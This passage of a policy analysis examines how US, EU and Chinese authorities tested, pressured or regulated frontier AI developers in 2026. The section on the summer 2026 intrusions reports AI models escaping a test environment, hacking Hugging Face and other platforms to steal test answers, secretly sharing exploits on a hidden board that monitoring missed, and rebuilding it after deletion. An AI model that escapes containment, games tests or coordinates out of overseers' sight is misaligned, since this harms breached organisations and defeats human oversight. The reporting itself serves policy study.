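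The White House then became more involved in the centre's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan in October to transfer three senior CAISI officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

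A White House official cited coordination problems as a reason for the change. There is a reasonable case for it, because CAISI sits several levels down in a department with many other concerns, and decision-makers can easily ignore it. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer ABC News's specific questions about CAISI. It said that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) and had commissioned a report on risks from a council of science advisers.

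Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. ABC News reports no case of this, and its account of the reporting arrangement relies on two anonymous sources. The halt to public reports is harder to defend as coordination, because without those reports outsiders can't tell whether anyone has muted a finding.

The UK's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders need not weaken a testing body. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI, and developers still publish some of its findings.

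Political control can also weaken deterrence. If presidential advisers can ignore a test result, a developer may gain more from lobbying them than from fixing a fault. If they can punish a company whatever the tests find, passing them protects the company less. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before a government order took the model offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

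### Lessons from other high-risk industries

Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes for other industries with dangerous technology. All seven were founded on the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, and all combined rewards and penalties to change companies' incentives to invest in security. The table uses the study's four elements to judge the AI bodies.

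| Element | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Weak: little money, no permanent director | Fairly strong for testing | Small for its duties | Large, but overstretched |
| Binding requirements | None | None | Yes, in the AI Act | Yes, for exports |
| Verification | Voluntary tests | Voluntary tests | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Investigations and checks on foreign buyers |
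| Enforcement | None | None | Fines and limits on sales | Penalties and refused licences |

Only the AI Office has all four elements for overseeing how AI developers behave, and its weak point is capacity. BIS has all four for exports, but ordinary export rules don't require a developer to test a model or to use it safely inside the company, so doubling the BIS budget would do little to control internal deployment. More money would improve UK AISI's tests, but it wouldn't oblige any developer to take part.

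Mitch and colleagues also compare four possible ways to regulate AI companies. Government-enforced standards would require an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. The institute could inspect companies in person, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations. They rate this option high for security and likely compliance, but it would burden companies the most. One intermediate option would make security a condition of selling AI to the federal government, and another would have an industry body certify companies. Self-regulation with government help, which is closest to CAISI's present role, rates low on security and compliance and imposes almost no burden.

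These ratings are expert judgements, and they partly follow from the definitions, since a voluntary scheme can't cover a company that declines to join. The study is about securing AI systems against theft and misuse, and it is easier to check whether a company has secured its servers than whether its model will behave safely. The older regimes therefore probably make verification look easier than it would be for frontier AI.

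### Could a small agency watch a few developers?

A small agency might be enough to oversee frontier developers, because there are so few of them. CAISI's testing agreements cover just five. This doesn't apply to BIS, which has to track chips through resellers and data centres around the world and processed 30,500 licence applications in 2025.

By a rough calculation, close oversight of the five developers might take 45 specialists and $45 million a year. Suppose that each developer produces six important models or updates a year, and that a team of six needs a month to test each one. That is 180 months of work, or 15 people employed all year. A permanent team of six at each company to follow internal use adds another 30. If each specialist costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, the bill is three times CAISI's budget but only about half of UK AISI's. Governments can easily afford this,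 but turning the money into effective oversight is difficult.

Much of the relevant experience is found only at the developers, which can pay more than any government agency. Recruiting from them gives an agency the skills it needs but raises questions about loyalty, and Burns's removal may make others hesitate to leave a company for CAISI. Transformer suggests that establishing CAISI permanently in law would help it attract people.

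Hiring more staff doesn't solve the problem of access. An agency of 45 or 450 people would still have to ask for the internal models, and a developer could refuse. With only five voluntary partners, the agency would also have a reason not to offend any of them, since losing one would reduce its coverage by a fifth. The AI Office can demand documents and source code, but it needs enough skilled people to understand them.

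The work also comes unevenly, which annual averages don't show. If three developers finished models in the same month, the agency would need 18 testers at once rather than 15 spread over the year. Developers will not normally delay a release while an agency waits for its budget, and governments expand too slowly to meet such a peak. The AI Office's next posts open during 2027, and BIS is still waiting for money that the administration requested for a fiscal year that has already begun.

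Classified work narrows the choice of staff further. Someone who tests whether a model could help build a weapon may need a security clearance as well as experience with frontier models, and few people have both. The results often have to stay secret too, so outside researchers can't find mistakes in them, and the public has to trust an agency whose director the White House can remove in four days.

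## What happened when the US government forced developers to act?

The US government put direct pressure on a frontier developer three times in 2026. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military contracts, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the administration relied on its powers over purchasing and exports, and in OpenAI's case on a request.

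### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. The company's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

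In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the people who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the talks broke down. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from federal work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger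 to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to replace it. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo giving the government's reasons, which was dated 2 March, three days after the penalty was announced.

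Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the contract did. By October Anthropic was taking in more than $200 million a day. But Amazon and Google, which supply most of its computing power, also sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, the announcement would have forced both companies to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and could have left Anthropic without chips.

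Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the health department and other agencies cut off access to Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

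Even so, Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Michael had written the memo calling Anthropic hostile. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency began using it.

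### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. It sued in California over the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement statute. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

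The final rulings followed the same pattern. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, but not the claim that the president had exceeded his own powers. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a supplier a risk? | The threat of sabotage by an adversary | Its conduct, whatever its motive |
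| Was Claude a risk? | Anthropic could not alter or shut down a delivered model | Built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing government tasks |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing before the penalty | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |

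The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law covers "any person", including someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Under those definitions a supplier needs no hostile intent, so a company that openly enforces a limit in its contract can be a supply-chain risk.

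Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's definition covers any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now endanger a supplier. Frazier (2026) also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the legislative record supports a narrower meaning than the dictionary does.

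The courts disagreed about motive even though both were judging the same conduct by the same officials, so the wording can't explain that disagreement. Lin relied on the sequence of events. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the restrictions were in force, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. One reason given in the memo for treating Anthropic as a risk was its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment.

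The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's judgement more weight. The majority thought the dispute was about a contract term, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Opacity is a reason to be careful with any frontier model, but a weak reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

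The two rulings can both stand for now because they concern different legal acts. Lin's ruling removes the government-wide order, the ban on doing business with Anthropic and the § 3252 designation. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of military systems and contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling. The government's earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

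### The order that took two models offline

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which is based on Mythos 5 but has safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using Mythos's hacking abilities. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The company disabled both models for everyone that evening, and Fortune had published the news by 12:25 a.m. the next day (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

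The government did not publish the directive or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which includes a power to send "is informed" letters. It works as follows:

1. The Commerce Department decides that an activity may contribute to the development of weapons of mass destruction.
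2. It writes privately to a company, informing it that the activity now requires an export licence. It does not have to publish a general rule first.
3. From then on the company breaks the law if it carries on without a licence.

The department has often used such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually name the customers. The directive to Anthropic covered every non-American, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

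The directive also applied inside the United States, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. A French engineer in San Francisco would therefore have lost access, just like customers in Paris. The directive explicitly covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.

A rule about foreigners led to a shutdown for Americans too, because online services don't normally know their users' citizenship. An internet address suggests where someone is, but not their nationality. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of all its users, who by its own count numbered in the hundreds of millions, before restoring access to any of them. Guessing was risky because a wilful breach of the Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A breach would almost certainly have been detected,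 since Fable 5 was a public product and anyone could see whether Anthropic had obeyed.

The evidence behind the directive is hard to assess. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, but the letter contained no details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak worked in only one specific case. It believed that the same technique would draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained available. If so, the danger remained after the directive removed Anthropic's product. However, Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, and the government published nothing that would let an outsider check.

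The company also objected that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to the whole industry. But it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The security researcher Peter Girnus, a critic of Anthropic quoted by Kahn, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. This explains how officials might have come to see Fable 5 as a security matter, but not why a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing the model from hundreds of millions of people.

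The government lifted the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

### The request to OpenAI

The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. OpenAI held back the general release, and the limit ended in early July. People disagreed about whether OpenAI had needed the government's approval or had simply followed its advice.

There is a strong legal case that the government was only advising OpenAI. The executive order of 2 June had ruled out any mandatory licence, so OpenAI could have refused and released GPT-5.6. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding blame if someone misused the model in its first weeks.

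But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor to withdraw two models in one evening. A company in that position may treat a request as an order, even if nobody threatens it. The request was coercive if officials would have responded to a refusal with a letter like the one Anthropic received, and it was advice if they would have accepted the refusal. OpenAI may not have known which they would do, and outsiders can't observe it because OpenAI didn't refuse.

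A company can challenge an order in court, and the government may then have to produce its evidence, as it did in California. A request gives the company much less to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which Lin cites, the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure a group's business partners in order to suppress its speech. A developer relying on that decision would have to prove that officials had threatened it, and would probably also have to persuade a court that withholding a model restricted its speech. A developer that had agreed to wait a few weeks would have little reason to bring such a case.

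### How quickly and how lawfully the state can act

| | Pentagon and Anthropic | Commerce and Anthropic | Government and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Allow all lawful uses of Claude | Keep foreigners off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers |
| Tool | Two procurement laws and a presidential order | Probably an "is informed" letter | A request |
| Notice | Three days | None | Not public |
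| Developer's response | Refused and sued | Complied that evening | Complied |
| Outcome | Terms unchanged; Claude excluded from military systems | Both models offline for 18 days | General release delayed until early July |

The June directive shows that the US government can take a leading model off the market within hours. The Pentagon had much less success, although it threatened Anthropic with far greater losses. One reason is that the Pentagon wanted a lasting agreement to uses that Anthropic considered wrong, and a company can refuse to sign for as long as it can bear the losses. The Commerce Department only needed Anthropic to switch off a model, which takes minutes and is easy to check.

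The government's legal position was also stronger in June. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. Even a successful lawsuit might have come too late. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the president's February order. At that speed, a court would have suspended the June directive nine days after the government lifted it.

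This power has limits even when the developer is American. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that it controlled or rented. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people all over the world could have copied them within three days. The directive also came only after the public had used the model for three days, and anyone who knew the jailbreak could have exploited it in that time. To stop a launch, officials must know about the problem beforehand, and they rely mostly on voluntary tests such as CAISI's, which had little influence in June.

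There is also good evidence that the government was improvising. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two incompatible laws, and announced the penalty before completing the steps that § 3252 requires. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the record contained nothing about such measures. The Commerce Department regulated a mass-market product with a letter designed for particular exports, a year after announcing that it would rescind an earlier AI export rule as too burdensome. The government asked one developer for a delay while sending another a secret order, which it probably would not have done if it had a settled procedure.

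The government quickly reversed two of the three measures. It lifted the June directive after 18 days and ended the limit on GPT-5.6 in early July. The third, the designation under the 2018 law, has lasted nine months. Some damage also continues after a measure is reversed. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public shortly before the June directive, and Kahn suggests that investors might doubt whether a company that the government keeps singling out can stay at the frontier.

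Political retaliation is the hardest charge to settle. Lin found that the Pentagon's conduct was retaliatory, but the D.C. Circuit majority did not. No court examined the June directive. People were suspicious of it because the administration was still fighting Anthropic in court and officials had attacked the company as "woke". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, could not tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery".

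The request to OpenAI weakens the idea that the government only wanted to hurt Anthropic, because officials had also become concerned about a model from a company with much better relations with the administration. But OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order with no notice. The public facts are consistent with the government punishing Anthropic, but also with it realising after 12 June that a request caused less disruption.

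This uncertainty weakens deterrence, because developers can't be sure that better safeguards would protect them. If the government had published a standard for dangerous jailbreaks, every developer would have known what to fix before releasing its next model. Instead, it sent a secret letter only to Anthropic, without details.

### What the government did not reach

None of the three measures stopped anyone from training a model. While the June directive was in force, Anthropic kept its weights, staff and data centres and could have worked on Fable 5's successor. Only Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic might have interrupted training, if the Pentagon had applied it to cloud companies. Lin ruled that the ban went beyond what the law allowed.

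The June directive affected internal deployment by accident. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two models, but the reported terms let its American employees keep using them for research, including research on more capable models. A government worried about what a model could do inside a laboratory would have to restrict its use by everyone there, and probably limit what the model could access. Excluding foreign staff could also strengthen the developers that Washington can least control. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the directive would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

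None of the three measures applied to those foreign developers. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a Chinese model, but DeepSeek and Moonshot don't depend on American military contracts. An export directive can stop an American company from serving users in China, but not a Chinese company from releasing its own model. The United States can pressure such companies through the chips they need, which export controls already cover.

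### Other powers the president could use

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but executives would take the prison term seriously.

The Act might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a supplier reject one if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were regular terms. The Pentagon could have answered that those limits were negotiable, since Anthropic had already relaxed others. If the military had wanted a version of Claude retrained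 to refuse less, Anthropic could also have said that no such product existed.

The Act is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. But it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, so a president might try to assign a developer's data centres to other work. Using that power to halt a training run would rest on a new and contestable reading of the law.

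The Defense Production Act's power to collect information is more useful for oversight. In October 2023 President Biden used it to order companies to report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Biden's order covered models still in training, which none of the 2026 measures did, and a later president could issue a similar order without waiting for Congress.

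The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 reaches further abroad. It lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president could use it to freeze a Chinese developer's American assets or forbid American companies from dealing with that developer. The law is harder to use against an American developer, because the threat must come largely from abroad and the law doesn't cover purely American transactions. It also exempts the exchange of "informational materials", which helped TikTok block a ban in court in 2020. A developer whose model produces text and images would probably try the same argument.

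The Commerce Department can also prohibit technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. In 2024 it used this power to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban on a Chinese AI service could cut its developer off from American customers, but it would not stop the developer from training new models. It would also be much harder to enforce against open-weight models that Americans had already downloaded.

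## Can the European Union and China compel developers by law?

Unlike the United States, the European Union regulates frontier developers that are nearly all foreign. Its power over OpenAI and Anthropic comes from their wish to sell in its large market. China regulates its own developers, and its police can reach their offices, staff and owners. There is no public record of either the EU or China forcing a developer to stop training a model or to stop using one internally.

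### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The firm adds that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

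If those fail, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

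Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents aren't enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. Unlike CAISI, the European Commission has the right, under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), to demand the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and to make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers try.

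Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter.

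On paper, the Commission can keep a model off the European market. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it order this as an interim measure before opening proceedings. A withdrawal under Article 93 is only a request, but a provider that refuses it risks a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), understates these powers when he argues that the AI Office can't keep a model off the market and can at most impose fines. The power to order interim measures is untested, however, and a developer could argue that the AI Act authorised the Commission to write rules of procedure, not to create a new power to ban products. The Act also doesn't specifically list disobeying an interim order among its grounds for a fine.

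The official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets one maximum fine for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure: 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commentaries disagree about the maximum for refusing information, and Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the official text has no such lower tier. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion could therefore pay up to $1.2 billion for refusing to answer, rather than $400 million. With a lower maximum for refusing, it could have reduced its fine by hiding evidence of a worse breach.

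The percentage applies to revenue from the preceding financial year, so if a developer's revenue doubles in a year, the maximum fine equals 1.5% of its current revenue. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The intrusions of summer 2026

The first test of these powers followed a series of accidents. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models in a closed environment, but they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face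 to steal the answers to the test, according to The Next Web. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reports that the models also breached four other platforms.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises further details that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. Copies of the model had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where one copy could post a working exploit for the others. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and the company discovered it about two months later, when unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. OpenAI wiped the board and fixed the flaws that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The copies went back to sharing exploits and eventually broke into Hugging Face.

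Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The three incidents, the earliest from April, involved six runs.

OpenAI paused development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Apparently no government ordered the pause. It interrupted frontier research more than any of the three American measures of 2026 had.

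### The Commission's requests for information

Some sources date the Commission's requests to August and others to October, because it sent more than one set.

| Requests | Date | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | From 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of use |
| Copyright | Same week | More than 30 AI companies | Copyright compliance and summaries of training data |
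| The intrusions | By 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety practice |

The August date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's report two days later separates the safety questions from the copyright ones. MLex reported in September that more than 30 companies had received requests, but that figure probably comes from the copyright round. The safety questions went to fewer companies, and the Commission didn't name them.

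dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. On the same day the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel about loss of control. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave speeches that month listing security, external evaluation and monitoring as the subjects of the requests. Those are the August subjects, which helps explain why some accounts merge the two rounds.

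According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked the two companies about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk's summary appeared in late November and refers to "additional information", so it could describe a further set of questions, but it more likely describes the October set because the subjects match.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

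Even if proceedings open in December, five months will have passed since Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline in one evening. The Commission is slower partly because it must give a company its findings and a chance to respond before fining it.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The Commission may not have a case. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters argues that OpenAI probably had no duty to report the incident, because it was testing an unreleased model internally. The exemption protects ordinary laboratory work, but it may also cover the period when an accident is most likely, because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release.

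There are three ways around the exemption. One is to argue that a released model took part. The Digital SME Alliance, a European trade group, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, was already on sale in Europe. This is probably the Commission's easiest argument against OpenAI, but it doesn't cover the unreleased model. Anthropic's case is harder to judge because its incidents go back to April and involved an internal research model as well as named Claude models.

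Another is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to test its models in isolation, so its lawyers could argue that this was never a real-world test. Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. That is a reasonable aim for the law, but a court would still have to find support for it in the Act's wording.

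The Commission's own suggestion would have the widest effect. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. If the courts agreed, European law could apply to internal deployment, about which California receives only summaries. If they disagreed, a developer could use its best model for its own research for years without any obligation to the Commission. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, considers a case-by-case approach too uncertain for companies and wants the Act changed if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models.

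Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. OpenAI may have done so out of caution, without believing that it had to, so the notification doesn't settle whether another company could stay silent. The intrusions happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine, so both developers could argue that it can't punish earlier conduct. The Commission could reply that the duties themselves had applied since 2025.

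### What if Washington retaliates or a developer leaves?

The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act suggests that it opens cases quickly and finishes them slowly. Christoph notes that the Commission began proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, then pursued TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined no company in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening that case, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

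Christoph argues that the proceedings changed companies' behaviour anyway, because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality saw the Commission asking detailed questions. Such scrutiny may also work on AI developers, which need to protect their reputations and reassure investors. But Christoph does not measure how much the platforms changed.

American retaliation could make the Commission hesitate. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Washington had already acted on an earlier dispute in December 2025, when the State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the United States weeks after the fine on X.

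A developer that expects such pressure to work has less reason to fear a fine. Even if its breach is public, the hypothetical developer will be deterred from a breach worth $500 million only if it thinks the chance of a maximum fine is above 42%. Few companies would put the chance that high, because the Commission has never fined an AI developer under the Act.

A developer could also keep its model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation. If the hypothetical developer gets $8 billion of its annual revenue from the EU, it won't leave altogether to avoid a single fine of $1.2 billion. Launching a new model there three months late would cost far less, because at most $2 billion of sales fall in that period and customers would go on paying for the older models.

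Such a delay would take away most of the Commission's power over the new model, because the Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the European market. The delay wouldn't protect Europeans from the model, since an agent that escapes from a server in Texas can attack a company in Munich whether or not anyone in Germany can buy it. By September, MLex was reporting that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website. Scannell adds that a model barred from the European market might still be available on the internet. This is especially true of open-weight models.

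### China's control of its own developers

Chinese law mostly applies when a company offers a model to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice the process works like a licence:

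1. The company tests the model's answers. The technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable.
2. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, with information about its training data and its lists of banned keywords.
3. Provincial and national officials review the application, and may question the model themselves.
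4. The CAC adds the service to a public register, which had 346 entries at the end of March 2025.

Officials can later inspect a service, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and order its suspension. This gives the CAC a power over releases that no American agency has by statute. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company doesn't have to register a model it uses only for its own research. European law has a similar gap.

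The review is also mainly about content. The 31 risks include challenges to the political system, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. A model can pass this review and still be dangerous. CAISI reported in September 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI has a national interest in this result, and it tested downloaded weights instead of DeepSeek's own public service, but these factors alone can't explain such a large gap. Publishing the weights also weakens control over content. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid.

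China's frontier safety rules are weaker than its content rules. An official framework published in September 2025 lists loss of control and help with biological or chemical weapons among the risks of AI, but it is only guidance. There is no well-documented case of Chinese authorities delaying or withdrawing a model because of a dangerous ability. The lack of known cases is weak evidence about what they would do, because an official could stop a release with a phone call and outsiders might never hear of it.

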